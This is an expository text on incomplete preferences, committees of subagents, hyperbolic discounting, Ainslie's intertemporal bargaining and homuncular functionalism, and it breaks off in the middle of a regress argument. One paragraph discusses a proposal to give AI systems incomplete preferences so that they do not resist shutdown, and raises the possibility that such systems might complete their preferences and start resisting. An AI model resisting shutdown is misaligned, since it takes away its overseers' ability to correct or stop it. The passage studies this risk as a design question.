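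Wentworth pointed out that *incomplete* preferences seem to escape this argument. A person might refuse to swap mushroom pizza for anchovy, and also refuse to swap anchovy for mushroom. No trader can exploit these refusals, because the person never trades. Two people sharing a pizza would behave the same way if one preferred mushroom, the other preferred anchovy and each could veto a swap. Wentworth argued more generally that we can view any system with incomplete preferences that avoids exploitation as a committee of utility maximisers. One of his examples was a financial market, where every trader can turn down a trade.

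This would also be a reason to model people as committees, but the argument is about behaviour. A single agent might refuse both swaps because it lacked information about the pizzas or the time to compare them. The committee describes the agent's choices and need not correspond to parts inside it.

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such a system can be rational. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and Lorell argue that a committee with vetoes misses gains that all its members would welcome. In the example of the food and water modules, the veto keeps the animal in place, with a food value of 2 and a water value of 1. If the animal instead went left with 55% probability and right with 45%, the expected food value would be 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × 1 = 2.1, and the expected water value 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × 2.5 = 1.125. Both are better than staying, although each module would veto one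 of the two possible results.

In one example, John and David share a pizza and receive random offers to swap it for another. David values mushroom at 1, pepperoni at 2 and anchovy at 3. John values mushroom at 2, pepperoni at 3 and anchovy at 1. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy, because John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

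They could sign a contract in which each gives up that veto. If each of the two swaps then happened ten times, they would eat anchovy as often as before, mushroom ten fewer times and pepperoni ten more times, which both prefer. If the swap from anchovy to pepperoni happened twice as often as the other, David would lose too much anchovy. They could correct this by tossing a coin beforehand to decide whether David has to give up his veto. Whichever way the coin lands, a single utility function can describe their new preferences. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that committees with vetoes have an incentive to become single utility maximisers.

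Wentworth and Lorell present this as an informal argument and acknowledge several gaps. John and David may not find terms that suit them both if they disagree about which offers are likely. John and David also plan ahead when they sign the contract but ignore the future when they trade, which is odd behaviour for one person. Wentworth and Lorell reply that this makes more sense if a designer or natural selection shapes the preferences beforehand.

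The argument also matters for a proposal in AI safety. The philosopher Elliott Thornley had suggested building AI systems with incomplete preferences so that they would not resist being shut down. If such systems tended to complete their preferences, they might start to resist shutdown.

One response blames the veto rule, rather than the incomplete preferences, for the missed gains. A system could compare whole plans in advance, discard any plan that another plan beats for every member, and stick to one of the rest. In the food and water example, it would discard staying. It could still have no preference between going left with a probability of 52% and with a probability of 58%, since the first is better for water and the second for food. It would miss no gain that would benefit both modules, and it would never have to decide how much food a unit of water is worth. An observer could still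 describe either choice as that of a single agent that counts a unit of water value as 0.8 units of food value, because at that rate left and right are equally good and both beat staying.

Both the contract and the plan work only if the members keep to them. The water module gains from the lottery between left and right only if the animal goes right when the lottery requires it, even though the food module's values favour staying. John and David can hold each other to a written agreement, but it is unclear what would enforce an agreement between two modules in a brain. Natural selection or learning could instead change the rule that combines the modules' values, which would give the animal the benefits of a bargain without the modules having to make one.

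## Hyperbolic discounting and conflicting interests

The food and water modules disagree because each learns from its own reward. Even when a single process sets all of a person's values, she can be in conflict with herself if her preference between two rewards depends on how soon she can have them. The writer John Cheever wrote in his journals that he woke at three in the morning full of guilt about his drinking, yet reached for the whiskey bottle every noon. In a review of the psychiatrist George Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will*, Scott-Kakures uses Cheever to illustrate Ainslie's theory. On this account, Cheever always seeks the greatest reward he can expect, but his preferences reverse as a drink comes near because of the way he discounts delayed rewards.

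### Two discount curves

Write $A$ for the amount of a reward and $D$ for its delay. The fixed fraction γ from reinforcement learning gives *exponential discounting*:

$$V = A\gamma^D$$

*Hyperbolic discounting* divides the amount by a number that grows steadily with the delay:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

The constant $k$ sets how steep the curve is. If $k$ is 1 per day, the first day of delay cuts a reward's value to half its full amount, but the second day only cuts it to a third.

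*Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict “Eyes Open” Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) compares hyperbolic and exponential discounting for a reward worth 10 immediately and 1 after ten units of delay. After one unit, the hyperbolic value is 5.3 and the exponential value is 7.9. After 40 units, they are 0.27 and 0.001, respectively.

Suppose someone with a $k$ of 1 per day can have either 50 or, three days later, 100:

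| Days until the smaller reward | Value of 50 | Value of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 25 | 20 |
| 0 | 50 | 25 |

When both rewards are far off, this person prefers the 100. Two days before the smaller reward is due, the person values the two equally, and from then on prefers the 50, although neither reward has changed and the person has learned nothing new.

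Hyperbolic discounting does not always produce a reversal. If the rewards are $A_1$ and $A_2$ and the larger comes $L$ days after the smaller, their values are equal when the smaller is

$$\frac{A_1 L}{A_2 - A_1} - \frac{1}{k}$$

days away. Here that is 50 × 3 / 50 − 1 = 2. If $k$ were less than one third per day, the answer would be negative, and the person would prefer the 100 all along.

With exponential discounting, the larger reward is worth $2\gamma^3$ times as much as the smaller, however far away the rewards are. When γ is 0.9, this ratio is 1.46 and the person always prefers the 100. When γ is 0.7, it is 0.69 and the person always prefers the 50. An exponential discounter can therefore be very impatient, but their preference never reverses as the rewards get closer.

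### Evidence for reversals

In a 1981 experiment by Ainslie and Herrnstein, pigeons chose between a small amount of food and a larger amount that came four seconds later. Picoeconomics, Ainslie's online overview of his theory, reports that the birds took the small amount when it was available immediately, but shifted to the larger one as the delay before the small amount rose to 12 seconds. In an earlier experiment, some pigeons, but not all, learned to peck a key whose only effect was to prevent a small, immediate reward from being offered later. This is stronger evidence that a bird's preference changes over time, because an animal with consistent preferences would gain nothing from pecking the key.

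Scott-Kakures quotes Ainslie's account of a demonstration in which more than half of an audience usually say they would take $100 now over $200 in three years, but almost everyone prefers $200 in nine years to $100 in six. The hyperbolic equation predicts the preference for $200 in nine years for any value of $k$, because the discounted values of the two sums can never be equal more than three years before the $100 is due.

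Answers given on a single day can only show a *static* reversal, in which a person chooses differently for the near and the distant future. In a *dynamic* reversal, the person makes a choice, waits, and then chooses differently. A static reversal does not guarantee a dynamic one. Someone who is short of money this month might take the $100 now, but correctly expect that in six years they will be able to wait. Sharma and Khan (2021) report in *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula* that people returned to choose again in only a few studies, with mixed findings.

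Some studies that found static reversals could detect them only in the predicted direction. If people answer a little inconsistently, such studies will count accidental switches in that direction and miss those in the other. Sharma and Khan avoided this by presenting the choices in random order. They also adjusted the sums to each person's discount rate so that the choices would be about equally difficult for everyone. Their 24 participants chose the smaller sum 61% of the time when it was available immediately, and 28% of the time when the researchers added the same delay to both sums. This effect is large but again static, and several other studies have found no reversals.

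Part of the effect may come from risk. In an experiment by Keren and Roelofsma, which Sharma and Khan describe, 82% of people chose the earlier reward when it was immediate, while 37% of a different group chose it when it was 26 weeks away. The difference was much smaller when both rewards were uncertain. Keren and Roelofsma concluded that people treat an immediate reward as certain and a delayed one as less certain.

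The simple equation is also only an approximation. Berns, Laibson and Loewenstein (2007) report that three units of reward after 11 seconds are worth about as much to pigeons as eight units after 20 seconds. No value of $k$ fits this result, because even the steepest hyperbola leaves a reward at 20 seconds with 11/20 of its value at 11 seconds, so the eight units should be worth at least 4.4 units at the earlier time. Either the pigeons value eight units at less than 8/3 times the value of three, or their discount curve has a different shape.

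### What an interest is

Picoeconomics defines a reward's *interest* as the mental processes that a person learns because they obtain that reward, much as "the coal interest" means everyone who profits from coal. Cheever's interest in whiskey might include the walk to the cupboard, daydreams about the first glass and a stock of excuses, while his interest in a productive evening might include giving the bottle away after breakfast. Because the two rewards are dominant at different times, either interest can gain by blocking the other in advance. They rarely try to eliminate each other, because a plan to drink will fail if it means becoming an alcoholic, and a plan to stay sober will fail if it rules out too much comfort in the present.

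An interest need not correspond to a brain region, because the same circuits could evaluate both the whiskey and the evening's work. Ainslie thinks it matters little whether the brain has separate centres for different kinds of reward. A person has only one set of limbs and limited attention, so whatever process chooses between rewards acts as a single reward centre.

Interests also differ from momentary selves. Cheever at noon is one momentary self, who exists only then and has all of Cheever's desires at that time. He still wants a productive evening, though less than he wants the whiskey. The interest in working is therefore present at noon but loses to the interest in drinking, and it is dominant again the next morning.

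A controller evaluates actions by a particular method, while an interest can use several methods to obtain its reward. Someone with an interest in drinking, for example, might pour a drink out of habit but have to plan how to reach the shop before it closes. It remains open whether an interest is an agent, because some of the processes that make it up may represent the reward they lead to, while others may be only stored responses.

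Scott-Kakures objects that the theory explains a different problem from the one that interests many philosophers, which is how a person can reach for the bottle while believing that it would be better not to. A reversal explains why Cheever's preference at noon differs from his preference in the morning, but implies that at noon he simply prefers the whiskey. Ainslie replies that a belief about which option is better can itself be a tactic for resisting temptation, one that sometimes fails. Scott-Kakures grants that this may explain why people *appear* to be inconsistent at a single moment, but asks whether the hyperbolic curve explains weakness of will or only describes it, which depends partly on what produces the curve.

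### One valuation process or two

Many economists use a simpler curve, known as beta-delta or quasi-hyperbolic discounting. An immediate reward keeps its full value, while any delay at all multiplies the value by a fraction β, with ordinary exponential discounting on top:

$$V = \beta A\gamma^D \quad \text{when } D > 0$$

Suppose β is 0.4 and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore over a few days. The reward of 100 is then worth 40, and the reward of 50 is worth 20 until it becomes available, when its value jumps to 50. The preference reverses only at that point, whereas with the hyperbolic curve it reversed two days earlier.

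Ainslie argues that this does not fit the evidence. People who prefer $50 in one year to $100 in three years often do not prefer $50 in four years to $100 in six. None of these rewards is immediate, so β applies to all of them equally and should not affect the choice.

The two parts of the beta-delta curve suggest two systems, one impatient and one patient. In a 2004 experiment, McClure and colleagues scanned the brains of 14 people as they chose between sums of $5 to $40. The earlier sum was due that day, in two weeks or in a month. The ventral striatum (the lower part of the striatum), the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex were more active when the earlier sum was due that day. Areas in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active regardless of the delay. They concluded that an impatient system and a patient one compete to control the choice.

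From 2007, Kable and Glimcher challenged this conclusion. According to Sharma and Khan, Kable and Glimcher found that activity in the three supposedly impatient regions tracked how much a person valued both immediate and delayed rewards. These regions may therefore belong to a single valuation process, which responds more to immediate money because the person values it more. McClure and colleagues had tried to rule this out by removing the effect of value from their data, but they calculated value using a constant weekly discount rate. If their participants discounted hyperbolically, this calculation would have underestimated how much more they valued immediate money than delayed money.

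Kable and Glimcher found no preference reversals, and proposed that people discount from the time of the soonest available reward instead of from the present. In the earlier example, the 50 would always count as immediate and the 100 as three days away. Their relative values would be 50 and 25 however far off both rewards were, so the person would always choose the 50. A discount curve can thus be hyperbolic without making a person's preferences conflict over time.

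Later evidence does not clearly favour either account. Sripada and colleagues found that all three regions reflected the difference in value between the two options, but that the two cortical regions also responded to the presence of an immediate reward. Other researchers found that people with damage to the insula, a region involved in sensing the state of the body, were less drawn to sooner rewards. In Sharma and Khan's experiment, early activity in the insula predicted larger reversals, though they estimated the location of this activity from electrodes on the scalp. Bodily arousal may therefore explain some impulsive choices. Ainslie doubts that it explains most of them, because people also procrastinate over dull tasks and buy houses against their better judgment, and buying a house takes longer than arousal lasts.

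A single valuation process with a hyperbolic discount curve is enough to make a person prefer sobriety in the morning and whiskey at noon, so the theory of interests does not depend on whether the brain has one valuation process or several.

### Many exponential learners

A learner that updates its values one step at a time can't easily produce a hyperbolic curve, because applying the same discount factor at every step always gives an exponential one. Suppose it discounts each day by the one-day hyperbolic factor, 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. It will value a reward of 100 that is three days away at 100 × (1/2)³ = 12.5, while the hyperbolic equation gives 100/(1 + 3) = 25.

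Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, propose that the brain contains many exponential learners, each with its own γ, and acts on the average of their values. If the γs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is

$$\int_0^1 A\gamma^D\,d\gamma = \frac{A}{1 + D}$$

which is the hyperbolic curve with a $k$ of 1. Kurth-Nelson and Redish found that a few dozen learners come close to it. Even five learners can produce a reversal:

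| γ | 50 now | 100 in 3 days | 50 in 10 days | 100 in 13 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 2.7 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 12.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 50 | 34.3 | 1.41 | 0.97 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 72.9 | 17.43 | 25.42 |
| Average | 50 | 24.5 | 3.78 | 5.28 |

None of the five learners ever reverses its preference. The most patient one always values the 100 more, and the other four always value the 50 more. But from ten days away, the impatient learners assign almost no value to either reward, so the patient one determines the average. If each learner instead had one vote, the 50 would win by four to one at both distances.

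The result depends on each learner keeping its own values. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish made all the learners share one set of values, discounting over a chain of steps became exponential again. The result also depends on the mixture of γs. More fast discounters make the whole system more impatient, which might describe smokers and problem gamblers. A mixture of only very fast and very slow discounters gives a curve that is not hyperbolic. Kurth-Nelson and Redish call the learners "micro-agents", but only the whole system selects actions.

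Uncertainty can produce the same average as many learners, so a hyperbolic curve is not in itself evidence of them. Suppose an animal does not know the probability that an offer of food will survive each day, and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The expected value of a reward $D$ days away is again $A/(1 + D)$. If the animal makes choices about near and distant rewards on the same day, it will show a static reversal. But if it waits ten days and the offer is still there, it will have learned that the offer is fairly safe. It will then value the 100 in three days at about 79 and still prefer it to the 50, so there will be no dynamic reversal.

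### Dopamine neurons with different time horizons

Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, tested whether individual dopamine neurons differ in their discount rates. Mice smelled one of four odours, each signalling that water would arrive after a particular delay, from 0.6 to about 9.4 seconds. The researchers analysed 50 neurons in the ventral tegmental area. Some responded strongly only to the odour for the shortest delay, while in others the response declined gradually as the delay grew. An exponential curve fitted the responses of individual neurons better than a hyperbolic one.

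In a second task, mice watched a virtual corridor move past at a constant speed until they received water. As the reward approached, some neurons became more active and others less active. Different discount rates can explain this. If the value of the mouse's position rises from 1 to 1.1 in one step, a neuron with a discount factor of 0.95 should signal an error of 0.95 × 1.1 − 1 = 0.045, and one with a discount factor of 0.8 should signal an error of −0.12. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, the discount factors estimated in one task were moderately correlated with those estimated in the other (0.45), so the discount rate seems to be at least partly a property of the cell.

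A brain with several discount rates can distinguish a small reward soon from a large one much later, even though a single rate might give both the same low value. If one learner has a γ of 0.9 and another a γ of 0.5, a reward of 10 in three seconds is worth 7.29 to the first and 1.25 to the second. The ratio of these values, 5.83, would be the same for a reward of any size, so it reveals the delay. Masset and colleagues used the responses of the dopamine neurons to estimate when the water would arrive.

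These results support a richer code for future reward, but they are not evidence of separate interests. The mice did not have to choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later, and all the neurons responded to predictions of the same water. The neurons' discount rates did not correlate with the mice's anticipatory licking. In the accompanying simulations, the values did not control behaviour directly, because a separate network took them as input and produced the output. Two models also fitted the recordings about equally well, one in which all the neurons help to train a single set of values and one in which they train separate sets, as Kurth-Nelson and Redish's explanation of hyperbolic discounting requires.

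Some evidence supports a separation between brain regions. *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons* reports that in rats, dopamine signals discounted future rewards most steeply in the dorsolateral striatum, important for habits, and least steeply in the ventral striatum. This fits poorly with the idea that the ventral striatum belongs to an impatient system, though the delays for the rats were much shorter than the weeks in the experiment by McClure and colleagues.

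In Ainslie's theory, the interest in whiskey and the interest in a productive evening can discount delay at the same rate. They conflict because their rewards arrive at different times. A brain region with a long time horizon would therefore not be an interest in his sense, even if each region had its own values.

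## Bargaining between present and future interests

Someone who expects to want whiskey at noon can give the bottle away after breakfast. This is a *commitment device*, a step that removes a later option or makes it less attractive. Ainslie and Monterosso give other examples in *Will as Intertemporal Bargaining*. Gastric bypass surgery commits a person almost permanently to eating less. Keeping only healthy food in the house is a weaker commitment, since a binge then requires only a trip to the shop. Telling friends about a new diet means that breaking it risks losing face.

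But people also turn down drinks that are right in front of them, even when nothing stops them from accepting. This is harder for Ainslie to explain, because the interest in drinking is stronger at that moment. His answer is *intertemporal bargaining*, a strategic interaction between a person's present choice and the choices she expects to make later.

### Choosing a whole series at once

Take again a person with a $k$ of 1 per day, who can have 50 now or 100 in three days. She takes the 50, because the 100 is worth only 25 to her today. Now suppose that she will get the same offer every day for 20 days, and has to decide today for the whole series. Choosing between series in this way is called *bundling*. If a series is worth the sum of its discounted rewards, the two series are worth

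$$\sum_{j=0}^{19} \frac{50}{1+j} \approx 180 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{19} \frac{100}{1+(j+3)} \approx 190$$

so she now prefers the larger, later rewards. The preference changes when the series reaches 15 choices:

| Choices in the series | 50 each time | 100 each time, three days later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 114.2 | 88.5 |
| 10 | 146.4 | 134.7 |
| 15 | 165.9 | 166.2 |
| 20 | 179.9 | 190.1 |

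If she waits, she loses 25 on today's offer and 5 on tomorrow's, and neither gains nor loses on the one after that. On each of the remaining 17 offers, she already prefers the 100, by 1.8 to 2.9. These gains add up to about 40, which outweighs the loss of 30.

With exponential discounting, the 100 is worth $2\gamma^3$ times as much as the 50 in every pair, so the same ratio holds for any series of pairs. If γ is 0.7, the discounted values are 50 and 34.3 for a single choice and 166.5 and 114.2 for a series of 20, so the person takes the 50 however many choices she bundles.

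Bundling also works with the beta-delta curve, and more strongly. With a β of 0.4 and no other discounting, the single choice is between 50 and 40, while the series of 20 is between 430 and 800. Ainslie objects that this happens only if the person is already patient about everything that isn't immediate, and that a theory of self-control should explain how people become patient. That may be so, but since beta-delta discounting also produces a bundling effect, the effect alone can't show that people discount hyperbolically.

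### Today's choice as a test case

Outside a laboratory, nobody makes a person choose for 20 days at once. She can also take the 50 today and plan to wait from tomorrow onwards. From today's point of view, her options are worth:

| | 50 on the other 19 days | 100 on the other 19 days |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 50 today | 179.9 | 215.1 |
| Wait for the 100 today | 154.9 | 190.1 |

Whatever she does on the other days, she gains 25 by taking the 50 today. But she will be in much the same position tomorrow. If she reasons this way every day, she will get the series worth 179.9 instead of the one worth 190.1. This has the structure of a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone defects than if everyone cooperates. Here, the players are one person on different days, and waiting counts as cooperating.

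Her way out depends on her not knowing what she will do later. Her best evidence is what she does today, so a lapse today makes her expect more lapses. Ainslie calls this *recursive self-prediction*, because her prediction of her own behaviour helps determine it. If she has lost confidence that she will wait in future, she has less to gain by waiting tomorrow and is more likely to lapse again.

Suppose, for simplicity, that she will either wait on all the other days or on none of them. She puts the probability of waiting on all of them at $p$ if she waits today, and at $q$ if she doesn't. Waiting on those days is worth 165.1 and not waiting is worth 129.9, a difference of 35.2. She should therefore wait today if

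$$35.2\,(p - q) > 25$$

This requires a lapse to lower the probability of later restraint by more than 71 percentage points, which is a large effect for a single lapse. But if the offers continue for 100 days, a drop of 24 points is enough. A single choice matters more when more future reward depends on it, as with a person's health or sobriety.

Ainslie and Monterosso illustrate the role of prediction with a smoker who is trying to quit. If an angel tells her that she is destined to smoke a pack a day from tomorrow, whatever she does today, she has no reason to refuse a cigarette now. If the angel tells her instead that she will never smoke again after today, she still has no reason to refuse, because one cigarette will do hardly any harm. In both cases, $p$ equals $q$. Ainslie and Monterosso conclude that when a smoker does refuse a cigarette, her choice matters to her as a precedent. This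 assumes that the pleasure of one cigarette outweighs its harm. A smoker who thought otherwise could refuse it without making any prediction about herself.

### Bundling experiments

Ainslie and Monterosso describe an experiment by Kirby and Guastello, who offered college students a choice between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger one later. An auction had established how large the smaller sum had to be for a student to prefer it. In one condition, students made the choice five times, a week apart. In another, a single choice in the first week settled all five. More students chose the larger, later sums when they decided for all five weeks at once, and the same happened with slices of pizza. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, treat this bundling of choices as an established way to make people more patient. The size of the effect is less clear. Ainslie wrote in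 2012 that a much larger proportion of Kirby and Guastello's students chose to wait when their choices were bundled, but Ainslie (2021), in *Willpower with and without effort*, says that the results of this experiment and a similar one were not dramatic, perhaps because the series were short and the rewards small.

Ainslie and Monterosso ran a comparable experiment with eight rats. They measured how much immediate sugar water a rat valued as much as a larger, fixed amount three seconds later. In one condition, the rats chose separately on every trial, and in the other, each choice also determined the reward on the next two trials. All eight rats were more willing to wait when the choices were bundled. Rats have no cultural norms about thrift, so the effect does not depend on such norms.

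In both experiments, the researchers tied the choices together, so the results support the idea that animals and people add up discounted rewards, but not the idea that people tie their own choices together by treating each one as a precedent. Kirby and Guastello came closer to testing this second idea in a third condition, where they only suggested to students that their present choice might predict their later ones. The students became more patient, though less so than with real bundles. Some may have taken the suggestion as a hint about which choice was more sensible.

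A more direct test found little sign of self-prediction. Yaouanq and Schwardmann had 200 adults do long, boring tasks in two sessions a week apart. Two days before each session, the participants said how much they intended to do and how much they expected to do. They also said in advance how they expected the first session to change their estimates for the second, but showed little awareness that it would be informative. Ainslie replies that nobody had asked them to control themselves, so they probably did not regard their intentions as resolutions.

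That reply illustrates a problem that Bulley and Schacter raise in a commentary published with Ainslie's article. Ainslie allows self-prediction to be an explicit contract with oneself, a vague awareness or entirely unconscious. If people say they turned down a chocolate only because they foresaw its effect on their weight, he can answer that they were bargaining without knowing it. Bulley and Schacter suggest making the theory more specific so that evidence could contradict it. For example, people might predict their behaviour by remembering past lapses and imagining future ones, both of which require a brain structure called the hippocampus. If so, people with damage to the hippocampus should have trouble forming new resolutions but less trouble keeping to old routines.

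The best support for self-prediction may come from people who relapse. When drinkers, dieters or smokers give in after a period of abstinence, they often suddenly lose confidence that they can resist the next temptation. Ainslie cites a 1977 experiment in which craving followed the *belief* that one had drunk alcohol, whether or not the drink contained any. This counts against the view, held by many recovering alcoholics, that a single drink sets off an irresistible physical craving. Self-prediction would explain the result, but someone who has learned that drinking causes craving might also feel it for that reason alone.

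### Personal rules and excuses

A person who treats her choices as precedents needs to know which choices belong together. Ainslie calls the principles that group them *personal rules*. These are easier to keep if there is a *bright line*, an obvious boundary between keeping the rule and breaking it. An alcoholic can draw one between some drinking and none. He may tell himself that drinking on New Year's Eve will not affect the rest of the year, but the same argument works for his birthday, other people's birthdays and Saturdays. A dieter has no such line because she has to eat something. According to figures Ainslie cites, most smokers eventually quit for good and about half of alcoholics stop drinking, but only 5% of overweight dieters keep the weight off. The figures fit the theory but are weak evidence for it, because hunger differs from a craving for nicotine in many other ways.

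An exception to a rule does no damage if the person can distinguish it from the excuses she might make on any other day. Someone who runs every morning can skip a run because of a storm and still expect to run the next day. If she skips it because she doesn't feel like running, she has reason to expect that she will often feel the same way. Ainslie thinks this also explains why people can be delighted when something prevents them from keeping to a good routine, since they get a break without weakening the rule.

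Personal rules differ from the value-free habits described earlier, which depend only on how often a person has done something. With a learning rate of 0.1, a missed run lowers the strength of a well-established habit from 0.99 to 0.89, whatever the reason. On Ainslie's account, missing a run because of a storm should have almost no effect, while missing one out of laziness could end the routine.

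The same mechanism also causes problems. *Précis of Breakdown of Will* (Ainslie, 2005) lists several side effects of willpower, including too much concern with precedent and failures of self-control that are confined to one area of life but very hard to change. In the 2021 article, Ainslie gives the example of a student who tries to speak up in class and loses her nerve. If she sees this as a test of her courage in general, another failure would threaten her confidence with strangers too. She can protect that confidence by deciding that she can't talk in class, but this also removes her reason to try again. He compares the accumulated precedents to the rules of an old bureaucracy, each of which once had a purpose.

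Rules that nobody expects to break may need no effort. Ainslie cites studies in which Orthodox Jewish smokers had no urge to smoke on the Sabbath, and flight attendants had none during flights, though both groups had strong urges at other times. Massin and Gauchot object that a person with no urge has nothing to resist, so these are habits, not willpower. They argue that willpower of Ainslie's kind always takes effort, because a person has to see her current choice as an instance of something more general. Ainslie would say that the habit is the result of earlier bargains. The studies don't show who is right, because they found only that the urge was absent, and people may stop craving something in any situation where they never get it.

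### Planners, doers and suppression

Other theories of self-control give the patient side of a person its own means of controlling the impatient side. In the planner-doer model, which Thaler and Shefrin proposed in 1981, a farsighted planner sets policies but relies on a shortsighted doer to carry them out, and tries to keep the doer from giving in to temptation. Fudenberg and Levine's 2006 dual-self model similarly has a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves who care only about the present. The long-run self can override a short-run self, but this reduces the person's utility by an amount that depends on how much immediate reward the short-run self has to give up.

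Suppose that the long-run self does not discount rewards over a few days, and that overriding the short-run self subtracts 1.2 units of value for every unit of immediate reward given up. Waiting for the 100 is then worth 100 − 60 = 40, so the person takes the 50. If one decision covers five days, only the first 50 is immediate, so the amount subtracted is still 60. Waiting is then worth 500 − 60 = 440, compared with 250 for the smaller rewards. The dual-self model therefore also predicts that people will be more patient when they bundle their choices. Unlike Ainslie's theory, it allows the long-run self to wait when choices are separate, without treating today's choice as evidence about tomorrow's.

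Ainslie doubts that self-control needs a separate source of motivation, but his main objection to economists' models that include one is that a resolution can't survive being reconsidered while the temptation is present. In his theory, the same person is a planner when she sees her choice as one of a series and a doer when she sees it in isolation. She can therefore reconsider her plan in front of the temptation and still keep to it, with no separate faculty to enforce it. The theory has fewer parts than its rivals, but it relies more on a process that is very difficult to observe.

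People can also resist temptation by *suppression*, keeping their attention off the tempting option or damping their response to it. Ainslie compares the two methods to the tactics of a minority in a legislature. The minority can attach its proposal to a larger and more popular bill, as a person does when she bundles her choices, or it can refuse to let its opponents speak while it has the floor. Suppression takes effort for as long as it lasts, and fails once the person reconsiders. It is much easier to study in the laboratory than bargaining. When researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, people chose smaller, sooner rewards more often, even though they valued the options the same as before.

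People who resist temptation may not always be suppressing anything. Ainslie cites a study by Harris and colleagues as evidence that dieters suppress activity in the brain's reward centres, but Harris replies in a commentary that the study did not show this. While participants were dieting, their brains responded to the taste of foods much as usual, but far more strongly to how healthy the foods were.

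Several commentators doubt that willpower of any kind accounts for much successful self-control. Inzlicht and Friese (2021), in *Willpower is overrated*, note that in some studies of daily life, people who tried to resist a temptation succeeded less than half the time. Kristal and Zlatev add that people who score highly on tests of self-control are no better at resisting temptation, but arrange their lives to encounter less of it. They therefore recommend commitment devices and measures such as enrolling employees in a pension plan by default. Ainslie answers that the studies that found willpower ineffective were mostly about suppression, and that the good routines of people with high self-control are the outward signs of successful bargaining. This last claim would be more convincing if there were a way to tell routines that began as bargains from those that didn't.

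Heyman uses the accounts of people who gave up drugs to argue that they often quit because of who they wanted to be. The psychologist David Premack had smoked two packs a day for about 20 years when he left his children standing in the rain to buy cigarettes. He saw them in the mirror, turned the car round and never smoked again. Ainslie agrees that Premack came to see smoking differently, but thinks that a new self-image still has to survive the next temptation. He thinks it survives because each cigarette would count as evidence against it.

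Self-prediction could be important even if Ainslie is wrong about discounting. Ross (2021, *Is resolve mainly about resisting hyperbolic discounting?*) thinks Ainslie gives delay too much weight and uncertainty too little. Monterosso argues that moods and cravings also change what people want, whatever the shape of their discount curves, and that Ainslie's bargaining could counter these changes with little modification. The economists Bénabou and Tirole have already built a version of the bargaining model on the beta-delta curve. Bargaining requires only that a person expects her preferences to change and treats what she does now as a sign of what she will do then.

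### Whether a future self can punish an earlier one

In an ordinary repeated prisoner's dilemma, players cooperate partly because the others can retaliate. The philosopher Michael Bratman objected that retaliation can't happen within one person. If Cheever drinks on Monday, his Tuesday self has no motive to retaliate, and couldn't affect his Monday self even if he had one. So there seems to be no game or bargain between them.

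Ainslie accepts that nobody retaliates, but argues that the effect is the same. After Monday's lapse, Tuesday's Cheever has less hope of staying sober and so less reason to refuse a drink. He drinks because drinking now seems better to him, not to punish anyone. Cheever can foresee this on Monday, which gives him the same reason to stay sober as a threat would.

To show that the logic doesn't depend on retaliation, Ainslie had a roomful of people choose in turn between a dollar for themselves and ten cents for everyone. In a room of 30, each person gets $3 if they all choose the ten cents, but only $1 if they all choose the dollar. A player who chooses the ten cents gives up 90 cents. If each person has only one turn, later players can't single out an earlier player for punishment for taking the dollar. Ainslie says that choosing the ten cents makes sense only if the player expects later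 players to do the same.

That condition needs to be stronger. If the later players will choose the ten cents anyway, a player does better to take the dollar, just as the smoker does better to have her cigarette once the angel has promised that she will never smoke again. The choice has to influence later players, and in this example it must lead at least ten who would otherwise have taken the dollar to choose the ten cents instead. The last player influences nobody and should take the dollar. If everyone foresees this, the next-to-last player should take the dollar too, and cooperation can unravel back to the first player. A person trying to stay sober is in a better position because there is usually no known last day.

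The objection changes what "bargaining" can mean, but it does not defeat the theory. Cheever on Monday cannot make offers to Cheever on Tuesday or hold him to terms, as two people striking a bargain can. He can only predict how Tuesday's choice will depend on his own, and a single planner can do that. Dayan points out in a commentary that a model-based controller can represent that a lapse now makes later lapses more likely, just as it can represent any other consequence of an action. The comparison with a game is still useful because the person's preferences on different days conflict. Each day, she would most like to take the 50 that day and wait on all the others.

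Maglio and Hershfield argue that this reply leaves out a future self such as the smoker at 70 with damaged lungs, who has to live with the results of thousands of earlier choices and can no longer influence any of them. They compare her to the recipient in a *dictator game*, where one player divides a sum of money and the other has to accept whatever is left. Ainslie answers that treating the future as a single recipient hides the sequence of choices that makes self-prediction possible. But Maglio and Hershfield also cite experiments in which people took better care of their future selves after seeing a picture of their own face made to look old. The picture gave them no new evidence about what they would choose later, so caring about the older person is a more likely cause of the change than bargaining with the selves in between.

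## Homuncular functionalism

In the planner-doer model, a person saves for old age because a farsighted planner inside her restrains a shortsighted doer. The model explains her foresight only if something else explains the planner's. In psychology, an inner agent of this kind is called a *homunculus* (Latin for "little man"), a personlike entity in the head whose abilities are meant to account for the person's own. Figdor, in *The Fallacy of the Homuncular Fallacy*, traces the word to an old theory of reproduction that held that an embryo already contains the adult in miniature. *Homuncular functionalism* is the view that homunculi can be useful in an explanation, provided that each can do less than the whole it helps to explain.

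### The regress argument

Descartes warned his readers not to suppose that a second pair of eyes inside the brain looks at the images on the retinas. Those eyes would need a brain behind them, which would need eyes of its own. The same difficulty arises with choosing:

1. A person can make sensible choices, and this ability needs an explanation.
2. The proposed explanation is that something inside her makes sensible choices, and she acts on them.
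3. The inner chooser has the same ability as the person, so its ability needs an explanation too.
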